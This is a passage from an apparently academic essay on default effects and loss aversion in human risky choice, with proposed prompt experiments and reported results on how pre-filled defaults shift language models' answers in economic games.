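Only diminishing sensitivity predicts a complete reversal here, from preferring the £5 with no default to preferring the gamble when it is the default. In the other two versions, someone who starts from nothing sees both options as pure gains and is indifferent, unless m itself is curved. The price of £5.24 is also closer than £6 to what people ask for in experiments, but still above the expected value.

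Diminishing sensitivity doesn't guarantee a switch from risk aversion to risk seeking. Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of someone with about $1 million who faces an even chance of gaining or losing $100 and feels a loss three times as strongly as an equal gain. If this person expected exactly $1 million, they would pay $9.17 to avoid the gamble. If they expected one of five equally likely amounts between $999,900 and $1,000,100, they would still pay $3.66. Expecting some risk makes them less averse to this gamble, but they still prefer to avoid it.

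If they expected a much wider range, from $999,000 to $1,001,000, they would pay only $0.27, because a gain or loss of $100 would rarely change whether they ended up above or below the amounts they expected. But they would pay about $132,000 in all three cases to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing $500,000, because at that scale the money itself matters far more than their expectations. The default should therefore matter most when the stakes are small compared with a person's wealth.

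Many people at St Andrews gave the large top prize as their reason for keeping B, so they may have treated that prize as their reference point. Everything below it would then be a loss. In the £5 question, with £10 as the reference and the same square-root formula, the gamble is worth 1.84 and the £5 is worth 0.53. This preference for risk is much stronger than when the whole lottery is the reference point. However, this explanation is speculative, because many people without a default also mentioned the top prize.

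### Whether a default becomes the reference point

These predictions assume that a person given a ticket starts to measure outcomes against it. Kőszegi and Rabin define the reference point as what the person expected between first thinking about the outcome and shortly before it happens, rather than as whatever the person owns.

They illustrate the difference with someone who can pay $55 to insure against a 50% chance of having to pay $100. Her choice depends on what she expected, even with the same bank balance. If she expected to pay nothing, the $55 feels like a loss, and diminishing sensitivity makes her prefer to take the risk. If she had planned to buy insurance, the $55 is no longer a loss. Going without insurance would mean an even chance of being $55 better off or $45 worse off than she expected, so with typical loss aversion she buys the insurance.

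By this definition, a default that someone expects to exchange is not their reference point. Suppose a person knows in advance that they will receive a ticket and can swap it for £5. If λ = 2, following a plan to take the £5 is worth 5, while following a plan to keep the ticket is worth 2.5. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people choose the best plan they know they will follow, so this person plans to take the £5, and starting with the ticket does not affect their choice. For such planned choices, Kőszegi and Rabin prove that someone with linear m and no diminishing sensitivity always chooses the safer of two lotteries with equal expected values.

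The default at St Andrews falls between these cases because participants could expect a choice but could not plan which lottery to take.

Sprenger's students changed their risk attitudes depending on which option stayed fixed. This counts against the idea that people plan perfectly, because the best plan for each list of choices should have led to the same risk attitudes every time. Sprenger's explanation is that the students measured outcomes against the option they saw first. If so, a default could easily become the reference point, but so could an option that merely appears first in a question.

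Some evidence that expectations affect risk-taking comes from the game show *Deal or No Deal*. Contestants own a case containing an unknown prize, gradually learn which prizes it doesn't contain, and receive offers to sell it. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an analysis by Post and colleagues, which found that contestants turned down better offers after several rounds of bad news. Contestants may have been comparing the offers with what they had expected earlier, although they also owned the case throughout.

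Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, designed an experiment to separate expectations from ownership. It treated a mug and a pen identically except for how likely participants thought they were to own each one. Goette, Graeber and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points*, cite a later version of this study and exchange experiments by Ericson and Fuster (2011) as part of a literature with mixed results. Early experiments tended to support the theory, but later replications and extensions found smaller or contradictory effects.

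Goette and colleagues think the results are mixed because some people are gain-loving, meaning that λ is below 1 and a gain counts for more than an equal loss. The theory makes opposite predictions for these people, so a risky default makes the gamble less appealing relative to the safe option. In the £5 question with λ = 0.5 and no diminishing sensitivity, someone whose reference point is the £5 values it at 5 and the gamble at 6.25, so they take the gamble. If the gamble is the reference point, they value both at 6.25.

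Goette and colleagues tested this with 607 people and then repeated the experiment with another 417. Each person first received one of two objects and said how much they wanted and liked both. The researchers used these answers to estimate each person's λ, and their model classed 38% of people as gain-loving. Participants then received one of two new objects. Some decided whether to swap it for the other. For the rest, there was a 50% chance that the experimenters would make the swap even if the person chose to keep what they had.

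The possibility of a forced swap should make a loss-averse person more willing to exchange, because they may lose their object even if they try to keep it, but they know what they will get if they choose to exchange. A gain-loving person should be less willing to exchange, because they enjoy the possible gain more than they mind the possible loss.

With no chance of a forced swap, 38% of people exchanged their object, compared with the 50% expected if ownership made no difference. The chance of a forced swap lowered the exchange rate by only 0.4 percentage points on average. But loss-averse people became more willing to exchange and gain-loving people less willing, by roughly the amounts the theory predicts. The same pattern appeared in both samples.

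This is good evidence that expectations can affect reference points, although it relies on a model to classify people and involves objects rather than lotteries. It also suggests that many earlier experiments were too small. Goette and colleagues calculate that the theory predicts an average effect of 5.9 percentage points in their own experiment, and that they would have needed about 2,250 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

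Theorists also disagree about where reference points come from. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) proposes a model in which the reference point is the outcome that maximises a utility function with a penalty for losses. A default has no special role in that model.

The theory's prediction for a language model is even less clear. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that preferences take time to adjust to new beliefs. Someone who learns that they won't receive an expected $100 updates their expectations at once, but may still feel the loss five minutes later. A prompt usually presents the default and the alternative together, so an expectation has no time to form beforehand. An experimenter could describe the ticket in one message and offer the swap in a later one, but it is unclear from the theory whether that would be enough.

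### Whether loss aversion explains the endowment effect

If loss aversion causes the endowment effect, more loss-averse people should show a larger effect. Chapman and colleagues tested this in four surveys of 4,000 American adults in total. Participants said how much they would pay for lottery tickets and how much they would accept to sell them. They also made choices involving possible gains and losses, which gave three measures of loss aversion. Some of the choices determined how much they were paid.

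On average, people would pay 68% of a ticket's expected value to buy it and wanted 90% to sell it. The simple Kőszegi-Rabin model predicts a selling price of 100%, and it predicts a buying price of 68% for an even chance of a prize if λ is about 2.9. So the model fits the average prices fairly well.

The loss-aversion explanation doesn't fit the differences between people. Chapman and colleagues found almost no relationship between a person's loss aversion and the gap between their buying and selling prices. This held for all three measures of loss aversion, whether they calculated the gap as a ratio or a difference, and after they corrected for measurement error. Noisy answers are unlikely to be the reason, because people answered fairly consistently when asked similar questions twice.

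Buying and selling prices were also nearly uncorrelated, and any correlation was slightly negative. But each was strongly related to other measures of risk attitude. People who wanted a high price to sell a ticket also tended to require a large sure amount in place of a gamble in other questions. Buying prices correlated with answers to questions in which the sure amount was fixed and the gamble varied. As in Sprenger's experiment, people's risk attitudes seemed to depend on whether they were in effect buying or selling a gamble.

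Studies disagree about whether loss aversion is positively correlated with the endowment effect. Dean and Ortoleva earlier found a positive correlation among students, and Gächter and colleagues found one for a physical object in a non-student sample in Germany. Fehr and Kübler found no relationship in a representative German sample. Chapman and colleagues partly reproduced the positive result with students and saw hints of it among the 5–10% of their sample who scored highest on a cognitive test. The link may therefore be stronger in some groups than others, but it is too weak in the general population to show that loss aversion is the main cause of the endowment effect.

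They suggest two theories that fit their results better. One is that people pay more attention to the good features of something they receive for free. The other, Cautious Utility, is that people are unsure what something is worth and avoid trades they might regret. Someone who thinks a ticket is worth between £4 and £6 won't buy or sell it for £5, so they would keep whichever option they already had, even if they were not loss-averse when choosing between gambles.

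Loss aversion also predicts a status quo bias between lotteries with known odds, where Maltz and Romagnoli found none.

### Predictions for the £5 question

If the default becomes the reference point and λ is above 1, reference-dependent theory makes these predictions for a person, or for a language model whose answers follow the same rules:

- Making the £5 the default should increase the preference for the £5, compared with making the gamble the default. All three versions in the table agree on this.
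- With loss aversion alone and independent comparisons, a risky default should produce indifference at most. A language model that followed this rule would choose the gamble no more than about 50% of the time, after averaging over the order of the options.
- If comparisons are state by state, the default should win in both directions, and the chooser should want clearly more than £5 to give up the ticket.
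- With diminishing sensitivity, a risky default can produce a modest preference for the gamble, as well as a selling price slightly above £5.
- Choosers with a higher λ should follow the default more strongly. At λ = 1 the choice between the £5 and the gamble should not depend on which is the default, and below 1 the effect should reverse.
- Changing how likely the default is to remain in place should change the choice, even if the chooser owns the same thing throughout.

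## Other explanations of default effects, and a test that separates them in a language model

People may keep the lottery they start with even if losses bother them no more than gains. They may have no clear reason to switch, prefer to do nothing, take the default as advice, or think mostly about the default's good points. Any of these would lead people to choose a risky lottery more often when it is the default, as loss aversion would. But the explanations make different predictions about whether it matters who set the default, whether the chooser owns it, and whether the two options differ at all. An experimenter can vary all three in a prompt.

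### Inertia

Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argues that people keep what they have unless something gives them a reason to change. Gal also thinks preferences are vague. A person may have no clear preference between a mug and any sum from about $3 to $7, so they won't pay more than $3 for it or sell it for less than $7. This gap looks like loss aversion, even if losses feel no worse than gains. If preferences were precise, inertia would hardly matter, because someone exactly indifferent between the mug and $5 would switch for an extra penny.

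His simplest evidence is a choice with nothing to lose. He asked 110 students to imagine that they owned a quarter minted in either Denver or Philadelphia and could exchange it for one from the other city with almost no effort. More than 85% kept their coin. Loss aversion doesn't predict this, and Kahneman himself accepted that people don't feel a loss when they swap five $1 bills for a $5 bill.

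Gal applies the same idea to gambles. Turning down a bet usually means leaving things as they are, so inertia could partly explain why people dislike bets. He asked 133 students how large the possible win would have to be for them to accept a 50% chance of losing $100. Fewer than 2% would take an even bet, and the median answer was $500. Earlier in the session, the same students had divided an imaginary $100 between an investment that paid a certain 3% and one that was equally likely to double their money or lose it all. Neither option was the status quo, and nearly 80% put some money into the risky one, although it paid less on average.

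These two tasks are too different to isolate inertia. Only 23% of students invested the full $100 in the risky option, the choice that matches the bet they later turned down. Others may have split their money simply because the question asked for two amounts.

Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, asked students about a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing 1,000 agoras. When asked whether they wanted to play, 32% said yes. When the same students had to choose between the gamble and "0 with certainty", 49% chose the gamble. But among students who saw the same sums written as 10 shekels, 53% agreed to play and 52% chose the gamble. So an accept-or-reject question can exaggerate loss aversion, but it doesn't always.

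Gal discusses a 1998 experiment by Gretchen Chapman that is awkward for his account. Chapman found that most people would trade an item for an identical one if she gave them a nickel, but that they were more reluctant to trade dissimilar items. Gal replies that a nickel is a clear reason to swap identical items but too little to settle a vague preference between different ones. His reply is reasonable, and it suggests adding a tiny bonus to the alternative as a useful test.

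Gal's other reply is less convincing. Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked people for a range of prices they might pay for something and a range they might accept for it. If vagueness explained the gap between buying and selling prices, the two ranges should have overlapped, but the buying range was usually well below the selling range. Gal says that the gap itself is the zone of vagueness. If so, his theory would fit almost any gap, and prices could hardly be evidence against it.

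Defaults can also have large effects outside the laboratory. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* estimates that 96% of older, low-income Americans with public drug insurance follow their default plan when it changes for reasons outside their control. Aversion to losing their old plan can't explain why they accept a new one. But they may not have noticed the change or may have found the plans too hard to compare, so the result isn't specifically evidence of vague preferences.

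### Preference for inaction

Keeping a ticket usually means doing nothing, so people who keep one may prefer inaction rather than the ticket itself. Ritov and Baron (1992) separated the two preferences by telling people they would lose the status quo unless they acted. People then favoured giving it up. When both options required action, they showed no preference for the status quo, and when both would change the situation, they still preferred the one that required no action.

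Schweitzer (1994) also found a preference for inaction, along with a separate status quo bias when neither option meant doing nothing. Baron and Ritov later found both effects (*Reference points and omission bias*, 1994). So a preference for inaction probably explains some, but not all, of the usual status quo bias.

Loss aversion might still explain the preference for inaction if people take the result of doing nothing as their reference point. In an earlier study, Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from flu. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could also kill the child. Those who were reluctant to vaccinate would accept, on average, a risk of death from the vaccine of only about 5 in 10,000. They may have counted deaths from the vaccine as losses and the flu deaths it prevented as smaller gains. This would explain why people became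 much less reluctant when they learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would otherwise have died of flu. But some people would accept no risk from the vaccine, and loss aversion can explain that only if they gave the gains no weight.

Regret may also explain why people stick with a default. Baron and Ritov (1994) described two investors, one who had kept his shares and one who had switched. Each made 6,000 shekels but would have made 10,000 with the other shares. Of 62 students, 68% thought the investor who had kept his shares would feel better. The same percentage said so when both possible outcomes were losses. Someone may similarly keep a lottery ticket because they would hate to give up a winner, whether or not they like the risk.

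A language model has to produce an answer whichever option it picks, so "doing nothing" exists only in the prompt's description of the choice. It could still have learned from human writing to favour the option that takes effect automatically.

### The default as a recommendation

People may also follow a default because they think whoever set it knows something. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) tested this with four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They concluded that default effects occur partly because a policymaker's choice of default can reveal the policymaker's attitude. On this account, following the default can be sensible. An employee who knows little about pensions may learn something from the fund her employer selected, unless the employer picked it at random.

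*Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) tested for this effect in a choice between light bulbs. Participants imagined that a contractor had fitted their home with either cheap, inefficient bulbs or expensive, efficient ones, and would replace them with the other kind at no extra cost. Among the 190 people analysed, 44% chose the inefficient bulbs when these were already fitted, compared with 20% when the efficient ones were. Participants then rated how much they had chosen a bulb because the contractor seemed to want it, because most people would choose it, or because it was easier. None of these ratings predicted whether they kept the default.

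This doesn't rule out implied recommendations as an explanation, even for light bulbs, because people may take a hint without realising it. A contractor's choice of bulb also probably carries less authority than a government's policy on organ donation. In the studies that Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled, defaults that looked like endorsements had larger effects.

Some people at St Andrews could have taken the risky lottery in their envelope as a suggestion, but Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou don't mention suggestions in any of the categories of reasons they report.

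### Attention to the default's strong points

Query theory holds that people comparing a default with an alternative look for reasons on one side at a time, beginning with reasons to keep the default. Recalling these makes it harder to think of reasons for the alternative. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007) found that people who owned a mug tended to first list reasons for keeping it, while potential buyers began with reasons for keeping their money. Reversing the order eliminated the endowment effect.

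Dinner and colleagues asked their participants to list their thoughts before choosing a bulb. They measured the order of those thoughts as

2 × (median position of thoughts against the default − median position of thoughts for it) / number of thoughts.

Here a criticism of the alternative counts as a thought for the default, and praise of the alternative counts as one against it. If someone lists three thoughts for the default followed by two against it, the median positions are 2 and 4.5, and the score is 2 × (4.5 − 2)/5 = 1, the maximum. If the two thoughts against it came first, the score would be −1.

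People listed more thoughts in favour of whichever bulb was the default, and tended to list them earlier. Of the people whose thoughts most favoured the efficient bulb, 6% chose the inefficient one, compared with 54% of everyone else. Differences in thoughts could statistically account for the default effect, though the evidence was weaker for the order of the thoughts (p = 0.07) than for their content (p < 0.05).

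These correlations don't show whether the thoughts caused the choice, since someone who already wants a bulb will probably think of its advantages first. A further experiment provides better evidence. The researchers controlled the order of the thoughts and found that this could reduce the default effect, which would be surprising if the thoughts were only rationalisations.

People might also keep the default because they don't consider the alternative. In the model Kovach and Suleymanov (2023) present in *Reference Dependence and Random Attention*, a person always considers the default, considers each other option only some of the time, and chooses their favourite of the options they have considered. The default doesn't change what the person prefers, but someone who prefers the safer lottery will still keep a risky default whenever they overlook the alternative.

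Under this model, someone who would sometimes leave a job in New York for one in California must prefer the California job, so they would never make the opposite move. If a language model often switched from lottery A to lottery B when A was the default, and from B to A when B was the default, overlooking the alternative could not be the whole explanation.

### Why a flip need not mean a changed risk attitude

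At St Andrews, 34% of people chose the riskier of two lotteries when there was no default, and 61% chose it when it was the default among three. A constant preference for whichever option is the default could produce this reversal without changing anyone's attitude to risk.

To see how, it helps to use log-odds. If *p* is the probability of choosing the riskier lottery, its log-odds are ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which is zero at 50% and negative below that. The log-odds are −0.66 at 34% and 0.45 at 61%, so the default increased them by 1.11. Now suppose that a default always adds 1.11 to the log-odds of its own option. If the safer lottery were the default, the log-odds of the riskier one would be

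−0.66 − 1.11 = −1.77,

which is a probability of about 15%. The three figures would be 15%, 34% and 61%, with the same underlying preference for the safer lottery throughout.

This is an especially natural possibility for a language model, because its choice probabilities come from scores for the possible answers. If the default adds a fixed number of points to the score of its own label, the majority choice flips whenever those points exceed the other option's lead. At a temperature of 1, a lead of 0.66 points and a default effect of 1.11 points give the St Andrews figures. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores would make the riskier lottery's probability 21% with no default and 71% as the default, a rise of 50 percentage points instead of 27. So researchers should compare default effects at the same temperature.

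The prediction of 15% depends on how the default works. One possibility is that some people are undecided, and that they split evenly when there is no default and keep the default when there is one. In that case, 54% of people must be undecided to produce the observed rise, and only 7% would choose the riskier lottery if the safer one were the default. If instead everyone has a clear preference but sometimes overlooks the alternative to the default, 20% would choose the riskier lottery when the safer one is the default.

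The predictions also depend on the comparison group. Among people who saw the same three lotteries as the default group but had no default, 45% chose the riskier one. The table shows what each mechanism predicts relative to each comparison group, ignoring the few people who chose the inferior third lottery.

| How the default works | Riskier choices with a safe default, starting from 34% | Starting from 45% |
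|---|---|---|
| A constant pull in log-odds | 15% | 30% |
| Undecided people keep the default | 7% | 29% |
| Some people overlook the alternative | 20% | 32% |

The predictions are almost identical from the fairer starting point of 45%. Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou probably could not have distinguished these mechanisms even if they had included a group with the safer lottery as its default.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested each option as the default in a choice between bonds and moderate-risk shares. The shares were chosen by 47% of people with no default and 63% when the shares were the default. If defaults exerted a constant pull, 31% would have chosen the shares when the bonds were the default, but 49% did. The groups were so small that this result is within one standard error of the prediction, so it is only weak evidence that the risky default had a special effect.

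*Status Quo Bias in Large and Small Choice Sets* (Dean, 2008) provides better evidence that a default can sometimes change people's attitude to risk. In its experiments with small sets of lotteries, a somewhat risky default could lead people to choose a much riskier lottery that was not the default, and some choices were even risk-seeking. A pull towards the default can't explain this, because it should take choices away from every other option. In larger sets, people moved back to the default, which Dean interprets as avoiding a difficult decision.

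According to *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences*, by Liu, McKenzie and Schachner, people often infer a stronger preference when someone leaves a default than when someone accepts it. Researchers should be similarly cautious about inferring a preference for risk when a language model keeps a risky lottery that was the default.

### Prompts for a direct test

Testing these explanations requires two lotteries with the same expected value, at stakes high enough to bring out differences between models. Suppose ticket K pays $4,000 or $6,000 with equal probability, and ticket M pays nothing or $10,000 with equal probability. Both have an expected value of $5,000, and M is a mean-preserving spread of K. The version without a default could read:

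> There are two lottery tickets. An organiser will draw one ball from 100 balls numbered 1 to 100. Ticket K pays $4,000 on balls 1–50 and $6,000 on balls 51–100. Ticket M pays $0 on balls 1–50 and $10,000 on balls 51–100. Which ticket do you prefer? Answer K or M.

To make M the default, the experimenter adds one of these passages before the question:

> **Held:** You own ticket M. You can exchange it for ticket K at no cost.
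>
> **Automatic:** You own neither ticket. The organiser will enter ticket M for you unless you choose K.
>
> **Suggested:** You own neither ticket and must choose one. The organiser suggests ticket M.

Swapping the letters in these passages makes K the default. The test also needs a version that sets ownership against inaction, as Ritov and Baron did:

> You own ticket M. The organiser will exchange it for ticket K unless you choose M.

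If the model favours M here, ownership matters more than inaction. If it favours K, inaction matters more, although a model that expects the exchange might also treat K as its reference point. Gal's account makes no clear prediction because he treats rejecting a default and changing the status quo as the same thing.

The experimenter should vary three other features.

Half the prompts should say that the organiser tossed a coin to decide which ticket to give, enter or suggest. The choice of default then carries no information about which ticket is better, but ownership and inaction are unchanged.

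**How the prizes line up.** In the prompt above, both tickets pay their higher prize on the same balls. The experimenter can reverse K's prizes, so that it pays $6,000 on balls 1–50 and $4,000 on balls 51–100, or give each ticket its own draw. Either change leaves each ticket's prizes and probabilities the same but alters how much someone could gain or lose by swapping.

This matters if a loss-averse chooser compares the tickets ball by ball. When both tickets have the same expected value, swapping is as likely on average to bring gains as losses, so its cost is

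(λ − 1)/2 × the average difference between the two payouts.

The payouts always differ by $4,000 when the good balls are matched, by $6,000 when the prizes are opposed, and by an average of $5,000 with separate draws. For λ = 2, swapping therefore costs the equivalent of $2,000, $3,000 and $2,500 respectively. A chooser who compares every prize with every other, as in the Kőszegi-Rabin model, should not care how the prizes line up.

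**Who receives the prize.** The model can choose for itself or for a user. In the second case, the user owns the ticket, is entered with it automatically or receives the suggestion. If the user already holds M, the model might take that as evidence that the user wants it. It should have no reason to do so if a coin toss decided who got which ticket.

Two defaults, three kinds of default, two ways of setting them, three arrangements of the prizes and two possible recipients give 72 versions. The versions without a default add six. Each should appear with the options in both orders and the letters K and M assigned both ways, which makes 312 prompts before adding the conflicting version and any rewordings. That is manageable if the experimenter can read the probabilities of K and M directly. Otherwise, sampling 400 answers to each prompt would give a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage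 points.

A separate set of prompts should offer two identical tickets that pay out on the same balls. Switching changes neither the payoff nor the risk, so loss aversion and risk attitude can't explain any remaining preference for the default. The experimenter can then add $1 to every prize on the alternative ticket. If the model still keeps its original ticket, it is following the default despite a clear reason to switch.

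### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the main predictions for a model whose answers follow each explanation. "Pull" means an increased probability of choosing the default.

| Explanation | K or M as default | Held, automatic or suggested | Coin toss | Matched or opposed prizes | Choosing for a user | Identical tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion, comparing every prize | K gains as default; M reaches 50% at most | Strongest when held | No change | No change | Weaker if only the model's own losses count | No pull |
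| Loss aversion, comparing ball by ball | Equal pull to either | Strongest when held | No change | Stronger when opposed | Weaker if only the model's own losses count | No pull |
| Inertia | Pull to either, unless one is clearly better | Held or automatic | No change | No change | No change | Strong pull, removed by $1 |
| Preference for inaction | Pull to either | Automatic, even against ownership | No change | No change | No change | Pull |
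| Recommendation | Pull to either | Strongest when suggested | Pull disappears | No change | Stronger if it seems to show the user's wishes | Little or no pull |
| Attention to strong points | Pull to either | Any that brings the default to mind first | No change | No change | No change | No pull |

Comparing K and M as defaults is the least useful way to separate the explanations, because most of them predict a shift toward whichever option is the default. Ball-by-ball loss aversion predicts shifts of equal size, as does a constant bonus for the default. The coin toss, the identical tickets and the arrangement of the prizes are more informative.

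Diminishing sensitivity changes the first prediction. With the square-root formula, λ = 2 and a reference point of zero when there is no default, making M the default should shift preferences about eight times as much as making K the default. Researchers would miss this difference if they tested only one default.

They can measure both the pull and the underlying preference from the log-odds of choosing M. Let *L*<sub>M</sub> be the log-odds when M is the default and *L*<sub>K</sub> the log-odds when K is. Then

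underlying preference = (*L*<sub>M</sub> + *L*<sub>K</sub>)/2

pull = (*L*<sub>M</sub> − *L*<sub>K</sub>)/2.

If the pull is constant, the underlying preference will match the log-odds with no default. Log-odds also avoid a problem with subtracting probabilities, which is the method Montero-Porras and colleagues use. An option that already has a 90% probability can gain at most 10 percentage points, so a default on the option the model already prefers may look weak even if its pull is as strong as any other default's.

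Query theory needs an additional test in which the model writes reasons before it answers. The experimenter can ask for the default's advantages first in half the prompts and the alternative's first in the rest. If the order of the reasons causes the default effect, asking for the alternative's advantages first should reduce or reverse it. A model that answers with a single letter writes no reasons, so a default effect in those answers would need another explanation, or would have to come from an equivalent process inside the model that the prompt can't control.

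### Controls for order, labels and repeated words

Swapping the order and the letters controls for a model's tendency to favour the first option or a particular label, but not for the extra mention of one ticket in every default passage. Xiao and colleagues list mere exposure, the tendency to like something more after seeing it more often, among the possible causes of status quo bias in people. A model might likewise give M a higher score just because the letter has appeared more often or more recently.

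A suitable control would be a sentence such as "Ticket M is blue and ticket K is green; the organiser printed ticket M on Tuesday." This gives M an extra mention without making it the default. If it increases the choice of M as much as the default passages do, the meaning of those passages probably isn't responsible for the effect. Putting the default passage before the description of the tickets in half the prompts would show whether the effect depends on how recently the model read the letter.

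Experiments with numeric defaults need a similar control. In anchoring, an irrelevant number influences a person's later answer, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought this could contribute to status quo bias when people choose an amount. Montero-Porras and colleagues asked models for a number and gave another number as the default. They leave open whether the models were anchoring, following an instruction or doing something else. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could put the same number in the prompt where it has no bearing on the choice, as in "This is form number 18."

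The model answers the ticket test with a letter, but repeating "$10,000" could still draw attention to M's top prize. The default passages therefore mention no prizes, and a control prompt could say that the organiser sold 10,000 tickets last year.

Each passage also needs several wordings, because small changes in wording can greatly affect how closely a model follows a default. The experimenter should also check that K and M together account for nearly all the probability of the model's next token. Otherwise, a model that was about to refuse or explain itself could appear to have a clear preference. Montero-Porras and colleagues set aside results in which the valid answers they could see accounted for less than 90% of the probability.

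### Separate measures of risk attitude and loss aversion

None of the explanations in the table requires a default to change how willing the model is to take risks elsewhere. To check for such a change, the experimenter can ask, "In general, how willing are you to take risks, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (very willing)?" This question should come after the model chooses a ticket in half the trials, and between reading about the default and choosing in the other half, because a model that has just picked M might give a high rating only to be consistent with that choice.

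The model should also choose between two new lotteries with no default. If having M as the default in the original choice makes the model take more risk in the new one and give a higher answer to the general question, a change in risk attitude becomes a more plausible explanation.

Dean's finding suggests adding a third ticket that pays $20,000 with 25% probability and otherwise nothing. It has the same expected value as the other two but is riskier than either. If making M the default only adds a constant pull towards it, the probabilities of choosing K and the new ticket should both fall, but their ratio should stay the same. If the new ticket gains relative to K, the default has made the model favour risk more generally, or has at least made large prizes more attractive.

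The experimenter can offer a choice between $0 for certain and a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing $1,000. If the value of money is roughly linear, the experimenter can estimate λ by finding the smallest win that makes the gamble as attractive as the $0 and dividing it by $1,000. For example, a model that needed a win of $2,000 to find the two options equally attractive would have a λ of about 2.

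The wording should present both options equally, as in "Choose between X and Y". Asking whether the model would accept the gamble makes refusal the status quo, so the estimate of λ would include some of the default effect it is meant to explain. Ert and Erev compare two studies of an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500. In one, 45% of people said they would play, while in the other, 78% chose the gamble over a certain $0.

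Each gamble should also have its own prompt, because Ert and Erev found that people appeared loss-averse when the break-even gamble was among the least attractive in a list, but not when it was in the middle. They also found that people appeared more loss-averse when the same payoffs were written in larger numbers, so the experimenter should repeat some questions with the amounts in cents.

If a model with a λ close to 1 still keeps whichever ticket it starts with, something other than loss aversion must be responsible.

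## How defaults in the prompt shift language models' choices

Nobody seems to have given a language model the ticket test, but researchers have labelled one option as the default in shared-resource games, baskets of hidden prizes, and choices between jobs or shares. Most models shifted towards the default, often more than people do. The size of the shift varied with the wording, the task and how much the model reasoned first. But in the test closest to a choice between a safe and a risky default, GPT-4.1 seems to have ignored which shares were the default unless the prompt told it to be biased.

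### Games with a number already filled in

Montero-Porras and colleagues tested four OpenAI models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4) along with Llama 3.3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. They left out Claude and Gemini because they could not read the probabilities of those models' answers directly, and they switched off reasoning in the OpenAI models. Each model played each of the two games once, as one of four players.

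In the resource game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared pool. If the group takes *X* tokens in total, it earns

2.3*X* − 0.025*X*²,

and each player's share depends on how much they took. The group earns most when each player takes about 11.5 tokens. If all four players look after only themselves, each takes about 18, and if they take more than 92 between them, everyone loses. The researchers used defaults of 0, 11, 18, 23, 26 and 30. Nothing in the game recommends 26, so a model that moves to 26 when it is the default is probably just following the default.

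In the contribution game, each player starts with 50 units and can contribute up to 30 to the group. If contributions total at least 60, players keep everything they have left. Otherwise they lose 90% of it. An equal share of the 60 would be 15, and the defaults were 0, 15 and 30.

Every prompt with a default included a line such as "Your extraction this round: 26", followed by one of four sentences. The table gives the mean default pull for each sentence. A pull of 0.53 means that making a number the default made the model 53 percentage points more likely to choose it.

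| Sentence after the default | Resource game | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| "A value of 26 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number." | 0.70 | 0.32 |

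The third of the four sentences had the least effect in both games. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that permission to choose freely weakens a default, but all four sentences give that permission, and the fourth gives it in nearly the same words as the third. The difference may instead come from the phrase "shown by default", which makes the number sound like a feature of the screen.

"The system suggests" moved choices toward the default only as much as "pre-filled" did in the resource game, and less in the contribution game. If models simply took defaults as advice, it should have had the strongest effect. Repeating the number doesn't explain the pattern either, because the third sentence had a weaker effect than the first, which is the only one that doesn't repeat the number.

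### How much one model can change

The averages hide some extreme changes. These are the probabilities that individual models gave to the default number in the resource game, without subtracting what they gave it when there was no default:

| Model and default | "Pre-selected" | "Pre-filled" | "Shown by default" | "The system suggests" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, default 18 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
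| Llama 3.3, default 26 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.1, default 18 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1, default 26 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, default 18 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5, default 26 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

With a default of 18, Llama almost always answered 18 after three of the four sentences and almost never after the fourth, a difference of more than nine points in log-odds. With a default of 26, it almost never answered 26, whatever the wording. A researcher who tried only one default and one sentence could have concluded either that Llama always follows defaults or that it never does.

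The other models don't share one pattern. "Shown by default" made GPT-5.1 answer 18 much less often but hardly changed how often it answered 26. GPT-5.4 nano answered 18 more often with that sentence than with "pre-selected".

Default pull seems to depend on both the model and the wording, so a result from one model with one wording may not hold for another wording. Montero-Porras and colleagues say that wording, rather than the model, is the main influence, but their averages don't support this. In the resource game, model averages across the four sentences ranged from 0.32 for Llama to 0.77 for Gemma and GPT-5.4 mini, a wider range than the 0.42 to 0.70 between sentences. In the contribution game, model averages ranged from zero for Gemma to about 0.63 for GPT-5.4 mini.

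Loss aversion does not easily explain why the default's pull changes with the wording. The four sentences leave the payoffs and the default number unchanged, so if the default is always the reference point and the loss-aversion coefficient λ is fixed, the pull should be the same each time. The wording could affect whether the model treats the default as its reference point at all, but the theory would then need a separate assumption for each sentence, and λ would do little to predict which sentence produces the strongest pull.

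The games can't show whether defaults change risk attitude, because a player's earnings depend on what the other three do and the prompt gives no probabilities for their choices. A contribution of 30 units instead of 15 could reflect either caution about the group missing its target or generosity.

### When the default conflicts with the usual answer

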